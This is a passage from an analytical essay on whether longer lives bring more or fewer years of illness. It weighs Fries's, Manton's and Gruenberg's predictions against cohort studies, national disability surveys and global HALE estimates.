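The figure of 85 comes from extending two trend lines until they meet. Fries, Bruce and Chakravarty (2011), in *Compression of Morbidity 1980–2011*, repeat the calculation with newer data. In 2007, US life expectancy at birth was 77.9 years, and people who had reached 65 could expect to die at 83.6 on average. Since 1900, life expectancy at birth had risen by 0.268 years per calendar year, and the expected age at death of 65-year-olds by only 0.063. The two figures can be equal only if nobody dies before 65, so Fries treats the age at which they would meet as the highest possible average:

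77.9 + 0.268x = 83.6 + 0.063x

The lines meet after about 28 years, in 2035, at age 85.4. If we use the trends since 1980 instead, they meet in 2083 at age 89.8.

Changing the starting date moves the limit by more than four years, so it isn't a firm limit. The calculation also assumes that 65-year-olds will keep gaining years as slowly as before, but a treatment for ageing would change that rate. Fries and colleagues accept this, since their estimate is conditional on no "scientific elixir" changing the trend.

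Manton had already found evidence against the limit in 1982. Death rates above 85 were falling rapidly for both men and women, when gains among the oldest should have been shrinking if Americans were close to the limit. Life expectancy at 65 for white women, who lived longest, was rising faster in the 1970s than in earlier decades. Some theorists supported the limit with laboratory work in which human cells stopped dividing after 40 to 60 doublings. Manton replied that cells from donors of different ages suggested a century of life uses up only about 20 of those doublings.

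Since then, life expectancy has passed 85 in some groups. Japanese women reached it in the early 2000s and now average about 87. Fries and colleagues raised their US estimate to 90 in 2011 and still thought the highest possible average was almost certainly below 100. They dismissed forecasts of 150 to 200 years as the work of enthusiasts.

There is still a case for compression without a fixed limit on lifespan, but it is weaker. Delaying illness must shorten it if the age at death is fixed, but otherwise death may be delayed by just as much, leaving people ill for as long as before. In *The Compression of Morbidity*, Fries (1989) still assumed a more or less fixed life expectancy, but added the condition that, at each age, the rate at which people fall ill must drop faster than the death rate. By 2011, Fries and colleagues had dropped the assumption and kept the condition. They wrote that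 compression doesn't depend on whether the lifespan is fixed, and that it can happen while life expectancy is rising or falling.

This version is much harder to disprove because it is close to a definition. Illness expanding in a country wouldn't contradict it, since the condition wouldn't have held there. Fries and colleagues say that compression isn't inevitable and give Eastern Europe as a place where it didn't happen. Only the claim that prevention delays illness by more than it delays death could turn out to be false.

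A further technical problem is that the 1980 argument compares ages and the later one compares rates. *Morbidity compression in myocardial infarction 2006 to 2015*, a German study of heart attacks, treats these as two kinds of compression that can occur separately. Suppose the rate of new cases of an illness doubles with every five years of age, while the death rate doubles every eight years. Halving both rates would delay the illness by five years and death by eight, so people would be ill for three years longer. To delay the illness by eight years as well, its rate would have to fall by two-thirds.

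### The runners and the alumni

Fries and his colleagues looked for people who had delayed illness by more than they had delayed death. They followed two groups of older Americans for about 20 years. Each year, participants filled out a questionnaire that scored their difficulty with everyday activities from 0 (no difficulty) to 3 (unable to do them).

One study began in 1986 with 2,327 people, on average 68 years old, who had attended the University of Pennsylvania around 1940. The researchers grouped them by how many of three risks they had at the start: smoking, obesity and lack of exercise. Those with none reached a disability score of 0.1 about 8.3 years later than those with two or three, but died only 3.6 to 3.9 years later than people in the riskier groups. That implies between four and five fewer years of disability, although a score of 0.1 is a very low threshold.

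The other study began in 1984 and compared 538 members of a running club for people over 50 with 423 healthy people from a university community. The comparison group reached an average disability score of 0.15 after 7 years, and the runners reached it after 19. A tenth of the comparison group had died after 8 years, and a tenth of the runners after 16. By these measures, disability came 12 years later for the runners and death 8 years later, which Fries and colleagues describe as modest compression.

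The obvious weakness is that the runners chose to run. A 58-year-old with a bad knee or early heart disease is less likely to belong to a running club, so the club's members would have stayed mobile for longer than average even if running had no effect. They were also five years younger than the comparison group at the start (58 against 63). If death rates double every eight years, the age gap alone would make the runners' death rate about a third lower. In addition, 2.1% of the runners smoked, against 12.9% of the comparison group.

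To deal with this, Fries and colleagues adjusted the disability results for age, sex, weight, smoking and disability at the start. They repeated some analyses using only people who had no disability when the study began. They also compared everyone who had ever run for more than a month with those who never had, in case some people had given up running because of poor health. The differences remained, but these methods can't account for factors that the researchers didn't measure, such as the early stages of a disease.

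Self-selection may also exaggerate compression in particular. Good general health would delay both disability and death. But people who move well are more likely to take up running, and the questionnaire mostly measures how well people can move, so self-selection could affect measured disability more than death. Fries and colleagues acknowledge that most such scales leave out sight, hearing, memory and psychological distress. Some of the conditions that contribute most to the global morbidity gap, including depression and hearing loss, would therefore barely affect the scores.

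The researchers recruited educated people to avoid simply measuring the effects of poverty. This makes the comparison fairer but the results less applicable to everyone else. Lantz (2020) describes a 1990 study which found that most preventable illness and disability in the United States was among people with low incomes and little education. The alumni and the runners show that some people live long lives with little disability, but not how many others could do the same or how to get them to. Manton made that objection in 1982, when he noted how hard it had been to reduce smoking.

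Randomised trials avoid self-selection, and Fries wrote in 1989 that in large trials, prevention had reduced illness more than deaths. That is better evidence for his mechanism, but a trial lasting a few years can't measure how many years people spend ill over a lifetime.

### Manton: illness will be more common but milder

Manton agreed with Gruenberg that chronic disease would become more common, but disagreed about why. A patient can live longer with a disease because doctors prevent its fatal complications, or because the disease itself progresses more slowly. In the second case, the patient is also less ill at any given age. Manton thought recent gains in survival came mostly from slower progression, and gave diabetes and high blood pressure as examples. He accepted that Gruenberg was right about Down's syndrome.

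He called his view "dynamic equilibrium" because he expected illness and death to be delayed together. Most of the damage that disables people also eventually kills them, so slowing it delays disability as well as death. People would live more years with a diagnosis but spend about as long severely ill as before.

Manton's evidence came from American death certificates, which give one underlying cause of death and can list other conditions the person had. He compared how often each chronic disease was the underlying cause with how often it appeared on the certificate at all. Among white men between 1968 and 1977, a disease listed on a certificate became less likely to be the underlying cause, for nearly every disease and age group he examined. Both frequencies were generally falling, but the frequency as underlying cause fell faster.

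This is indirect evidence about severity. Manton admits that the inference fails if far fewer people were developing the diseases. Doctors may also have changed how they filled in the certificates, which don't record how patients felt or what they could do.

A study of very old people in New England gives more direct support for separating disease from disability. *The Genetics of Extreme Longevity* reports that fewer than 20% of people who lived to 100 had avoided the major diseases of old age, and about 45% had developed one before they were 65. Even so, around 90% had put off disability until an average age of 93. But people who reach 100 are unusual and may cope with disease better than most.

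### The arithmetic behind all three

The three predictions share some arithmetic. If a person falls ill once and doesn't recover, their years of illness equal their age at death minus their age at onset. In a population, the number of people ill at one time is roughly the number who fall ill each year (the incidence) times the average length of the illness.

Suppose that everyone falls ill at 70 and dies at 80, and that 1,000 people reach 70 each year. Each person is ill for 10 years, so about 10,000 people are ill at any time. Suppose also that the illness has a severity of 0.3 on the scale used for HALE, so each year of it counts as 0.3 healthy years lost. The table shows three ways to add four years of life.

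| | Illness begins | Death | Years ill | Severity | Healthy years lost | People ill at one time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 70 | 80 | 10 | 0.3 | 3.0 | 10,000 |
| Prevention | 78 | 84 | 6 | 0.3 | 1.8 | 6,000 |
| Life-saving treatment | 70 | 84 | 14 | 0.3 | 4.2 | 14,000 |
| Milder disease | 70 | 84 | 14 | 0.2 | 2.8 | 14,000 |

The delays in the prevention row are roughly those seen in the Pennsylvania alumni. Life-saving treatment has the effect Gruenberg feared, adding four years of illness and increasing the number of patients by 40%. People are still better off, because their health-adjusted life expectancy rises from 77.0 years (80 − 3.0) to 79.8 (84 − 4.2).

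Whether Manton's case is an expansion or a compression depends on how we measure illness. The milder disease is an expansion if we count years with a diagnosis, which rise from 10 to 14. It is a slight compression if we weight those years by severity, because lost years fall from 3.0 to 2.8. If its severity were above about 0.21, it would be an expansion on both measures.

Prevention doesn't always shorten illness either. If a disease starts at 70 and kills people ten years later, delaying it by eight years moves death from 80 to 88, and people are still ill for ten years. Prevention reduces the years of illness only when something else, such as another disease or old age, limits how long people live. In 1980 Fries assumed that limit was a fixed lifespan.

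The same reasoning applies to rates. If a tenth of patients die each year, the illness lasts about ten years on average. If a new treatment halves their death rate, the illness lasts about twenty years, and the number of people ill eventually doubles even if the number of new cases each year stays constant. Prevention would have to halve new cases to keep the number of people ill unchanged. This is close to Fries's later rule that illness must fall faster than death.

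### One accounting rule

Hay and colleagues argue that the three views, which researchers have wrongly treated as rivals, are possible results of one accounting rule. The rule compares the years people no longer lose to early death with the years they live with disability. Morbidity expands if medicine turns a fatal disease into a chronic one. If more people have a disease but each case is less severe, the result is Manton's equilibrium. Compression occurs when the gains in survival come mainly from conditions that kill people without disabling them for long.

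This explains how Gruenberg could be right about Down's syndrome, Manton about diabetes and Fries about non-smokers who exercise. But the condition for compression seems incomplete. If a treatment saved 80-year-olds from sudden death and left them no worse than before, they would still go on to live years in which disability from other causes is common. In the Belgian figures, women spend 47% of the years they live after 80 with disability, compared with 18% of their whole lives. Every year added at that age would therefore raise both the number and the share of years with disability, unless disability after 80 also became less common. Hay and colleagues make much the same point elsewhere in the paper, where they write that survivors live to develop other conditions.

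The outcome depends on what the new treatments do and can't be predicted from an accounting rule. A forecast that AI will lengthen lives therefore implies nothing about illness unless it includes an account of how people will come to live longer.

We can still apply each view to a lifespan of 150 years, taking illness at 70 and death at 80 as the present pattern. On Gruenberg's view, illness would still begin at 70 and would last 80 years. On Fries's view, it would have to begin after 140 for people to spend less time ill than they do now. On Manton's view, people might live with chronic disease for 80 years. To keep the loss under three healthy years, the disease's average severity would have to fall from 0.3 to below 0.04, which is about a quarter of the European weight for moderate diarrhoea.

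Gruenberg's outcome is unlikely at that extreme, because doctors would have to rescue people from one fatal condition after another while their bodies went on ageing. It is more plausible for smaller gains. If AI mostly helps companies find drugs that keep cancer or heart patients alive for a few more years, the years of illness will probably rise. Amodei's list also includes prevention of cancer and Alzheimer's disease, which would work in the way Fries described. Slower ageing might neither add nor remove years of illness. *An Evolution-Based Model of Causation for Aging-Related Diseases and Intrinsic Mortality* (Levy and Levin, 2022) predicts that it would delay illness and death by about the same number of years.

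Manton also expected health care spending to grow as more people lived with diseases that need constant treatment, and he hoped longer working lives would help pay for it. Amodei relies on the same hope in his remarks about Social Security and Medicare.

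## What national surveys show about disability and illness

Gruenberg, Fries and Manton had very little survey evidence when they made their predictions. Testing those predictions requires at least two surveys, many years apart, that ask the same questions of the same kinds of people. England, Spain and the United States now have such surveys. The results differ between countries, and within a country they differ depending on what the interviewers asked.

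### England in 1991 and 2011

The Cognitive Function and Ageing Studies cover people aged 65 and over in Cambridgeshire, Newcastle and Nottingham. Interviewers visited one group around 1991 and another around 2011, and Jagger and colleagues compared the two. For both rounds, researchers took names from family doctors' registers, aiming for 2,500 people in each area, half of them aged 75 or over. The studies included people in care homes, whom the Belgian survey missed. The first round had 7,635 participants and the second had 7,796.

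Interviewers asked people to rate their own health and asked about the seven everyday tasks that define disability in the English study, from putting on shoes to carrying heavy shopping. They also gave a short test of memory and thinking with a maximum score of 30. Scores of 26 or more counted as unimpaired, 18 to 25 as mildly impaired, and below 18 as moderately or severely impaired.

The table shows how many years a 65-year-old could expect on each measure, calculated with the Sullivan method.

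| Years expected at 65 | Men, 1991 | Men, 2011 | Gain | Women, 1991 | Women, 2011 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All years of life | 13.0 | 17.5 | 4.5 | 16.7 | 20.3 | 3.6 |
| Without cognitive impairment | 9.4 | 13.6 | 4.2 | 10.1 | 14.5 | 4.4 |
| In self-rated good health | 8.8 | 12.6 | 3.8 | 11.2 | 14.3 | 3.1 |
| Without disability | 10.3 | 12.9 | 2.6 | 11.0 | 11.5 | 0.5 |

The same interviews support three different conclusions about women, depending on the measure of health. Women gained more years without cognitive impairment than years of life, so their years with impairment fell by 0.7, an absolute compression. Their years in fair or poor health rose by half a year, but the share of remaining life in good health rose from 67% to 70%, a relative compression. Their years with disability rose from 5.7 to 8.8, and the share of life without disability fell from 66% to 57%, which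 is both an absolute and a relative expansion.

Most of the extra disability was mild. Of the 3.1 extra years that women could expect to live with disability, 2.5 were years in which they needed help only with heavy housework or heavy shopping. Years with moderate or severe disability rose from 2.9 to 3.5 but stayed at about 17% of remaining life. Men had the same pattern with smaller numbers. Jagger and colleagues call this dynamic equilibrium, Manton's term. The shift towards milder disability fits Manton's prediction, but he hadn't predicted the rise in women's years with moderate or severe disability.

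Among people of the same age and sex, the odds of moderate or severe disability were 24% lower in 2011 than in 1991, but the odds of having any disability were 22% higher. The fall in moderate or severe disability disappeared once Jagger and colleagues allowed for better scores on the memory test. It seems that fewer people needed help with dressing or cooking mainly because fewer had cognitive impairment. Neither cognitive impairment nor worse sight or hearing accounted for the rise in mild disability. Jagger and colleagues suggest obesity and arthritis as possible causes but couldn't test them.

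The improvement in self-rated health may be due to more schooling and less deprivation. In 1991, 74% of the people interviewed had spent fewer than ten years in full-time education, compared with 27% in 2011, when a smaller share also lived in deprived areas. After Jagger and colleagues adjusted for education, deprivation and region, people were no less likely to report fair or poor health in 2011 than in 1991. A gain from more schooling would be hard to repeat, because the move away from very short schooling can happen only once.

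### The United States since 1970

Between 1970 and 2010, American life expectancy at birth rose by about nine years for men and six for women. Crimmins, Zhang and Saito (2016), in *Trends over 4 decades in disability-free life expectancy in the United States*, estimated that men gained 4.5 years without disability and 4.5 years with it, while women gained 2.7 years without disability and 3.6 years with it.

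The results were better for people who had already reached 65. Spiers and colleagues list gains of 4.7 years of life for men of that age, 2.7 of them free of disability, and 3.5 years for women, 2.4 of them free of disability. Crimmins and colleagues describe this as some compression because most of the added years were free of disability. That is a looser meaning than the usual two, absolute and relative compression. It wasn't absolute compression, because years with disability still rose for both sexes. Whether it was relative compression depends on what share of remaining life was free of disability in 1970. If that share had been 70% for men, a gain that was only 57% free of disability would have lowered it.

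Cutler, Ghosh and Landrum (2013) came to a much more cheerful conclusion in *Evidence for Significant Compression of Morbidity In the Elderly U.S. Population*. They used an annual survey of 10,000 to 18,000 people on Medicare, including those in care homes. A person counted as disabled if they had difficulty with any of twelve activities, such as bathing, walking, shopping or managing money. Between 1992 and 2005, life expectancy at 65 rose by 0.7 years and disability-free life expectancy by 1.6 years, so years with disability fell by 0.9, which is the absolute compression Fries predicted.

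Cutler and colleagues also linked the interviews to death records, which showed how long each person lived after answering. About 80% of people in their last year of life were disabled, and that share didn't change. Nearly all the improvement was among people who still had more than two years to live. Disability was therefore becoming more concentrated near the end of life, which a Sullivan calculation can't show on its own.

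The finding depends heavily on the years chosen. Chernew, Cutler and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Improvement in Disability-Free Life Expectancy in the U.S. Elderly Population*, extended the figures from 2005 to 2008. Over the longer period, life expectancy at 65 rose by 1.3 years, disability-free years rose by 1.8, and years with disability fell by 0.5, compared with 0.9 in the period ending in 2005. In the three added years, people gained 0.2 years without disability and 0.4 with it. Life expectancy was unusually low in 2005, so part of the difference is probably chance. But most of the fall in disability happened in the few years up to 1997, and the paper cites a review of several national surveys that found further declines between 2000 and 2008 only among people over 85.

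### Why the American studies disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from the ages studied. The Medicare analysis starts at 65, while much of the increase in disability in the longer study was among younger people. Between the ages of 20 and 64, American women gained 0.9 years of life from 1970 to 2010 but lost 0.6 disability-free years, which implies about 1.5 more years with a disability. USC Today, the news site of Crimmins's university, mentions several possible reasons for the increase among younger people, including changes in drug use, more attention to mental health, and more diagnoses of autism and attention-deficit disorders. More diagnosis would raise recorded disability even if people's health stayed the same.

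The results also depend on whether researchers count disease or disability. When Cutler and colleagues counted years with a major disease such as cancer, heart disease or Alzheimer's, they found a gain of 0.6 years without disease and 0.1 with it. They no longer found absolute compression, although they were studying the same people over the same period. Old people also reported more arthritis and diabetes, but a given disease disabled them less often than before. Chernew and colleagues estimate that the share of old people with a disability fell by 7.4 percentage points between the early 1990s and the late 2000s. The fall would have been only 1.8 points if each disease had stayed as disabling, and only how common each disease was and how close people were to death had changed.

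This is good evidence for Manton's view that disease would become more common but less severe. Changes in people's bodies may not explain the whole decline in disability, though. The Medicare survey also asked about basic physical abilities, such as walking a quarter of a mile or carrying a moderate weight. The share of people with difficulty in at least one of these fell by less than 3% between 1991 and 2009, while the share with difficulty in daily activities fell by 22%. Chernew and colleagues mention ramps, accessible buildings and assisted living among the possible reasons for the part of the decline they couldn't explain. A woman with bad knees may stop counting as disabled when she moves to a flat with a walk-in shower, even if her knees are no better.

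Cutler and colleagues also attribute the conflicting findings partly to studies that leave out care homes. If more frail people stay in their own homes, a survey of private households will record rising disability even when the population is no more disabled than before. This is a problem for some surveys, but it doesn't explain why Cutler's findings differ from those of Crimmins and colleagues, who used census data to include people in institutions.

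The American studies even disagree about whether women fared better than men. In the Medicare data, years with disability fell by more for women than for men. But in *Disability-Free Life Expectancy Over 30 Years*, Freedman, Wolf and Spillman (2016) found that from 1982 to 2011 older men spent a growing share of their remaining life free of disability, while older women fell further behind them. Their last set of figures comes from a different survey from the earlier two, so the switch may explain some of the change.

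### Years in pain

Results are worse for pain than for any other measure. In *Are We Adding Pain-Free Years to Life?*, Zimmer, Sun and Duynisveld (2024) used data from the Health and Retirement Study, a survey of the same older Americans every two years. Interviewers ask respondents whether they are often troubled with pain and, if so, whether it makes usual activities such as household chores difficult. Zimmer and colleagues followed about 78,000 changes from one interview to the next between 1993 and 2018 and applied the multistate method, so their figures don't have the time lag of a Sullivan calculation.

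Between 1993 and 2016, remaining life expectancy at age 70 rose from 14.1 to 15.9 years for men and from 16.6 to 18.4 years for women. Expected years with pain that limited activities rose from 1.4 to 3.5 for men and from 3.1 to 5.2 for women. The pain-free share of remaining life fell from 81% to 61% for men and from 73% to 56% for women. At age 90, neither life expectancy nor years in pain changed much.

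The fall in the number of pain-free years is less certain than these figures suggest. For men, the number was 11.5 in 1993, 9.2 in 1998 and 9.6 in 2016, so a study starting in 1998 would have found a small rise. The 1993 figures come from a separate survey that later became part of the main one. The estimates also vary too much between rounds to be taken at face value. Estimated life expectancy for 70-year-old men was 15.8 years in 2006, 14.1 in 2008 and 16.3 in 2010, and real death rates don't change that quickly. The rise in limiting pain is more certain, at least for men, whose 2016 figure was significantly higher than the figure in every earlier round.

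Between 1993 and 2008, the share of remaining life that 70-year-old men could expect to spend with limiting pain rose from 10% to 19%. This is hard to reconcile with the Medicare survey, in which fewer old people reported difficulty with housework over roughly the same years. Zimmer and colleagues suggest that people may have become better at coping with pain. People may also have become more willing to mention it, and we can't tell from either survey which explanation is right.

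Pain also comes and goes. About one in five people with limiting pain had no pain at the next interview. For them, a treatment that shortened each bout could reduce the total time spent in pain even if it didn't delay the first bout.

Zimmer and colleagues also describe a broader comparison of successive generations of Americans, published by the demographer Collin Payne in 2022. Payne found that years with chronic disease expanded, years with disability changed little, and years in poor self-rated health were somewhat compressed. This pattern is close to the English one, except that disability got worse in England.

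### Spain and the United Kingdom

Spain's statistics institute ran large disability surveys in 1986, 1999, 2008 and 2020. *Changes in Disability, Severe Disability, and Dependence in Spain (1986–2020)* (Casillas-Clot, Nolasco and Pereyra-Zamora, 2025) combines them using two definitions of disability. The narrower one covers sight, hearing, mobility and self-care, which all four surveys asked about. Between 1986 and 2020, life expectancy at 65 rose by 3.3 years. By this narrower definition, disability-free years rose by 4.5 and years with disability fell from 7.1 to 5.9, an absolute compression.

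The broader definition includes more activities and accounts for severity, but the 1986 survey didn't collect enough data for it. The total years a 65-year-old could expect to live with disability hardly changed, from about 6.4 in 1999 to 6.5 in 2020. Years with severe disability, meaning that a person can't do at least one basic activity, rose from 3.6 to 4.2, while years with mild disability fell. This shift from mild to severe disability goes against Manton's prediction and is the opposite of what happened in England, where nearly all of the increase was in mild disability.

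Most of the rise in severe disability came after 2008, and it was largest among the very old. At 85, years with severe disability rose from 2.2 to 3.4, while life expectancy rose by only one year. Casillas-Clot and colleagues used only the answers from private households, so a change in how many frail people live in institutions could account for part of the rise. They also found more years of dependence, but they counted anyone who needs another person's help or a technical aid as dependent, so someone who gets a walking frame and can go out again would presumably add to the total.

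More recently, self-rated healthy life expectancy at birth in the United Kingdom has fallen from about 63 years to just under 61 in a decade, according to the Office for National Statistics. Life expectancy hardly changed over that time, so people can now expect roughly two more years in which they wouldn't describe their health as good. The three predictions don't cover this case, because they all concern what happens when people live longer.

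The decline may have started before the pandemic. According to figures Spiers and colleagues collected from the same office, UK women gained 0.4 years of life between 2009–2011 and 2015–2017 but lost 0.2 years of good health. Men gained 0.8 years of life and 0.4 years of good health.

The fall is compatible with the English studies, which found better self-rated health at 65. The national figure is calculated from birth, so it also reflects how people in their thirties and forties rate their health, and it covers a later period. People's expectations of health may also have risen, and other measures are needed to distinguish that from a real decline.

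### The 2021 review

Spiers and colleagues searched for every recent English-language study of these trends in rich countries and found 28, from 11 countries, covering periods between 1970 and 2017. In most countries, healthy years grew less than life expectancy. Swedish women were the clearest exception. Between 1992 and 2011, their life expectancy at age 77 rose by 1.1 years, while their expected years without disability rose by 1.6. In a second Swedish survey, disability-free years also rose faster than life expectancy.

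Surveys in other countries either show the same pattern as in England or give conflicting results. Life expectancy for Norwegian women aged 50 rose by 6.8 years between the mid-1980s and 2006–2008. Their expected years in good health rose by 5.4, but their expected years without disability rose by only 0.3. Belgian women's life expectancy rose by a year between 2001 and 2008, but their expected years without disability fell by 0.7. In South Korea, two studies used the same data for overlapping periods. In one, healthy life expectancy at birth rose by more than life expectancy, and in the other it rose by about half as much. The studies differed mainly in how they measured health.

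Spiers and colleagues conclude that disability in later life has expanded in a number of rich countries. Their broad definition of expansion makes this sound worse than the underlying figures. In most of the studies they reviewed, people gained both healthy and unhealthy years. They list the English results for self-rated health as evidence of expansion, while the original study called the same results a relative compression, though Carol Jagger is an author of both papers. Spiers and colleagues rated only three of the 28 studies as good on every quality criterion, and ten reported too little about their methods to be judged.

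### How surveys can mislead

A small change in a survey question can look like a change in health. Until 2002, people in the Medicare survey could report no trouble, a little trouble or a lot of trouble seeing or hearing. That year the survey added a more severe answer to each question, "no usable vision" and "deaf". The share of people reporting any trouble fell by four percentage points, far more than in any other year. Cutler and colleagues think that people with mild problems compared themselves with the new category and decided that they had no trouble. They could correct for this because the survey ran every year. The effect of the new wording would be much harder to notice with only two rounds, as in England.

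Better diagnosis makes health seem to get worse. Gondek, Bann and colleagues (2019), in *Post-war (1946-2017) population health change in the United Kingdom*, reviewed British evidence and found no improvement in any major chronic condition except dementia. Changes in how doctors diagnose and record illness probably explain some of this. In 2000, the blood sugar threshold for diagnosing diabetes fell from 7.8 to 7.0 millimoles per litre, so some people met the definition without any change in their blood sugar. From 2004, family doctors also had a financial incentive to find cases. Gondek and colleagues still think that most of the rise in diabetes was real, because it was too large for better detection to explain and new cases had been rising at a similar rate before the threshold changed. They are less sure about asthma and chronic lung disease, where publicity campaigns and new patient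 registers may have increased the number of recorded cases.

Rising expectations are the hardest problem to measure. Gondek and colleagues describe a British comparison in which the share of people reporting back pain lasting more than a day in the past year rose by 12 percentage points between the late 1980s and the late 1990s. But back pain bad enough to make it hard to put on socks or tights fell slightly among people aged 29 to 59. If back problems had become that much more common, severe pain would probably have increased too. People had probably become more willing to report ordinary aches. The same could be true of the American pain figures, though limiting pain also rose there.

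Questions about specific tasks should be less affected by this. In one of the English areas, what 85-year-olds said they could do matched what they managed in physical tests. But two large British surveys showed opposite trends in severe disability among people over 65. Between the mid-1990s and 2001, it rose from 13.5% to 15.3% in one survey and fell from 21% to 18% in the other. Gondek and colleagues couldn't find the reason for the difference.

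Fewer people now agree to take part in surveys, which matters if the frail are more likely to refuse. *A comparison over 2 decades of disability-free life expectancy at age 65* (Bennett, Kingston and colleagues, 2022) gives response rates of 81.7% for the first round of the English studies and 54.7% for the second. Jagger and colleagues checked whether the lower response rate could explain the improvement in cognition. They assumed that people who didn't respond had twice the risk of severe cognitive impairment, and the gain in unimpaired years stayed the same. This was an undemanding test, because women spent only about one year after 65 with severe impairment and five or more with mild impairment.

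Suppose instead that people who didn't respond were 50% more likely than those who did to have any impairment, mild or severe, in both rounds. Women's years with impairment would then have been about 7.2 in both 1991 and 2011, instead of falling from 6.6 to 5.9, although the share of life spent impaired would still have fallen. This calculation is rough because the published figures already include some correction for non-response, and some of the people who refused to take part were very active. The same assumption would make the rise in disability larger, so non-response of this kind can't explain that rise.

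### Where the surveys agree

We can compare the main results by dividing the healthy years gained by the years of life gained. A ratio above 1 means that years of ill health fell. A ratio between 0 and 1 means that healthy and unhealthy years both rose, and a negative ratio means that healthy years fell while life got longer.

| Population and period | Healthy means free of | Life gained | Healthy years gained | Healthy years per year of life |
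|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, both sexes at 65, 1992–2008 | Disability | 1.3 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Spain, both sexes at 65, 1986–2020 | Disability (narrow definition) | 3.3 | 4.5 | 1.4 |
| England, women at 65, 1991–2011 | Cognitive impairment | 3.6 | 4.4 | 1.2 |
| Spain, both sexes at 65, 1999–2020 | Severe disability | 2.2 | 1.6 | 0.7 |
| US, women at 65, 1970–2010 | Disability | 3.5 | 2.4 | 0.7 |
| US, women at birth, 1970–2010 | Disability | 6.4 | 2.7 | 0.4 |
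| England, women at 65, 1991–2011 | Disability | 3.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| US, women at 70, 1993–2016 | Pain | 1.8 | −1.8 | −1.0 |

The survey findings are most consistent on disease and cognition. British and American studies both find that people are living more years with diagnosed chronic disease, as Gruenberg and Manton expected. Cognition has improved in England, and Zimmer and colleagues cite an American study that also found a compression of cognitive impairment. Women live longer than men nearly everywhere but spend more years disabled. In Spain in 2020, women could expect 8.1 years with disability after 65, and men 4.8.

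The surveys show no consistent trend in disability. It fell among older Americans in the 1990s but rose among older people in England over a period that includes those years. The increase in England was mostly in mild disability, while the increase in Spain was in severe disability. None of the three predictions fits all of these countries, and Fries's has the least support outside the results on cognition, the Medicare survey and Spain's narrower measure.

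The choice of measure would matter just as much for gains from AI. If a new treatment gave 65-year-old women ten more years of life, in the same proportions as the years gained in England between 1991 and 2011, they would describe their health as good for more than eight of those years and be free of disability for fewer than two.

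## What global estimates show since 1990

National surveys are hard to compare because their questions differ, and together they cover only a few countries. The Global Burden of Disease study applies one measure of health, HALE, to 204 countries and territories in every year since 1990. Hay and colleagues estimate that the morbidity gap has widened in all but one of these countries and territories. But many of them have little data on illness, so the result depends heavily on statistical models.

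### How the study estimates HALE

The HALE figures come from an earlier paper by the same project, *Burden of 375 diseases and injuries, risk-attributable burden of 88 risk factors* (2025). Its data came from more than 310,000 sources, including disease registries, surveys and published research, according to Think Global Health's *Around the world chronic diseases are rising*.

These sources don't all define a disease the same way. One survey might count everyone who reports feeling depressed, for example, and another only people with a doctor's diagnosis. The researchers adjust the data to a single definition, then use models to estimate how common each condition is for every age, sex, country and year. Where a country has little or no data, the models rely on evidence from elsewhere.

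The next step is to multiply the share of people with each condition by its disability weight. Permanyer and Bramajo (2023), in *The Race between Mortality and Morbidity*, describe the rest of the calculation. Subtracting the losses from all conditions from 1 gives the average health of people in an age band, a number between 0 and 1. The Sullivan method then uses this number in place of the share of people without a disability:

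HALE = ΣHᵢLᵢ / l₀

Here Hᵢ is average health in age band i, Lᵢ is the person-years lived in that band, and l₀ is the number of newborns.

Suppose that among people aged 70 to 74, 40% have back pain with a weight of 0.1 and 10% have a more serious disease with a weight of 0.4. Each condition lowers average health by 0.04, so H is about 0.92. If the average person lives four years in that age band, about 3.7 of them count as healthy. (The researchers also make a correction for people with several conditions, to avoid counting the same loss twice.)

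Permanyer and Bramajo warn that the same number of unhealthy years could mean that many people see slightly less well or that a few have severe Parkinson's disease. Healthy life expectancy (HALE) could be the same in both situations, even though they would place very different demands on families and health services.

### Longer lives and wider gaps

Between 1990 and 2023, global life expectancy rose from 64.6 to 73.8 years and HALE rose from 55.9 to 63.1. The morbidity gap therefore grew by 1.9 years, or about 22%. The table gives Hay and colleagues' estimates for the world and some large groups within it.

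| | Gap in 1990 (years) | Gap in 2023 (years) | Share of life in poor health, 1990 | Share of life in poor health, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 8.8 | 10.7 | 13.6% | 14.5% |
| Women | 10.0 | 12.1 | 14.9% | 15.9% |
| Men | 7.6 | 9.3 | 12.3% | 13.0% |
| High-income countries | 10.6 | 12.7 | 13.9% | 15.7% |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 7.3 | 9.0 | 13.9% | 14.0% |

The United States had the widest gap in 2023, at 14.0 years, followed by Australia at 13.9 and Canada at 13.7. Americans spent 17.8% of their lives in poor health, a share that only Afghanistan exceeded, at 17.9%.

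A narrow gap isn't a sign of good health. The narrowest gaps were in Nauru, the Solomon Islands and Laos, and Hay and colleagues attribute the smaller gaps in poorer countries to shorter lives. A sudden rise in deaths can also narrow the gap. Haiti's was 7.2 years in 1990, 3.7 in 2010, when an earthquake devastated the country, and 8.8 in 2020. Palestine was the only place where the gap didn't widen between 1990 and 2023. Its gap had grown to 11.5 years by 2022, then fell to 9.8 in 2023, when the war in Gaza began.

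Hay and colleagues also report that the gap widened throughout adult life, and they infer that ill health is building up from early adulthood. But they calculate the gap at each age by multiplying the average loss of health by the share of people still alive, so the gap can widen because more people survive, even if people of that age are no less healthy than before. Suppose 70% of people live to 60 and have lost 15% of full health on average. The gap at that age is 10.5%. If survival to 60 rises to 80% and health stays the same, the gap becomes 12%.

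### How many of the added years were healthy

People gained 9.2 years of life between 1990 and 2023, of which 7.2 were healthy. That is about 78% of the added years.

About 78% of the added years were healthy, but people in 1990 already spent about 86% of their lives in good health. The added years therefore lowered the healthy share of life, to 85.5% by 2023, which is a relative expansion of morbidity. It would have been a relative compression if more than about 86% of the added years had been healthy. For absolute compression, healthy years would have had to grow by more than the total gain of 9.2 years.

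In high-income countries, only about half of the added years were healthy. Life expectancy there rose from about 76 to about 81 years, based on the gap between life expectancy and healthy life expectancy and the share of life spent in poor health. That gap grew by 2.1 years. Because the published figures are rounded, the healthy share of the added years could be anywhere from about 40% to 65%. In sub-Saharan Africa, life expectancy rose by about 12 years and roughly 86% of those years were healthy, so the share of life in poor health barely changed.

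The share of added years that are healthy depends largely on the ages of the people whose lives medicine and public health saved. A child who survives an infection usually has decades of good health ahead, while someone who survives a heart attack at 80 gains years in which illness is common. Permanyer and Bramajo found that in most regions, almost half of the life expectancy gained at the highest ages was unhealthy. Between 1990 and 2019, unhealthy years made up 65% of the gain in life expectancy for women and 41% for men in North America, compared with 14% for women and 12% for men in Africa.

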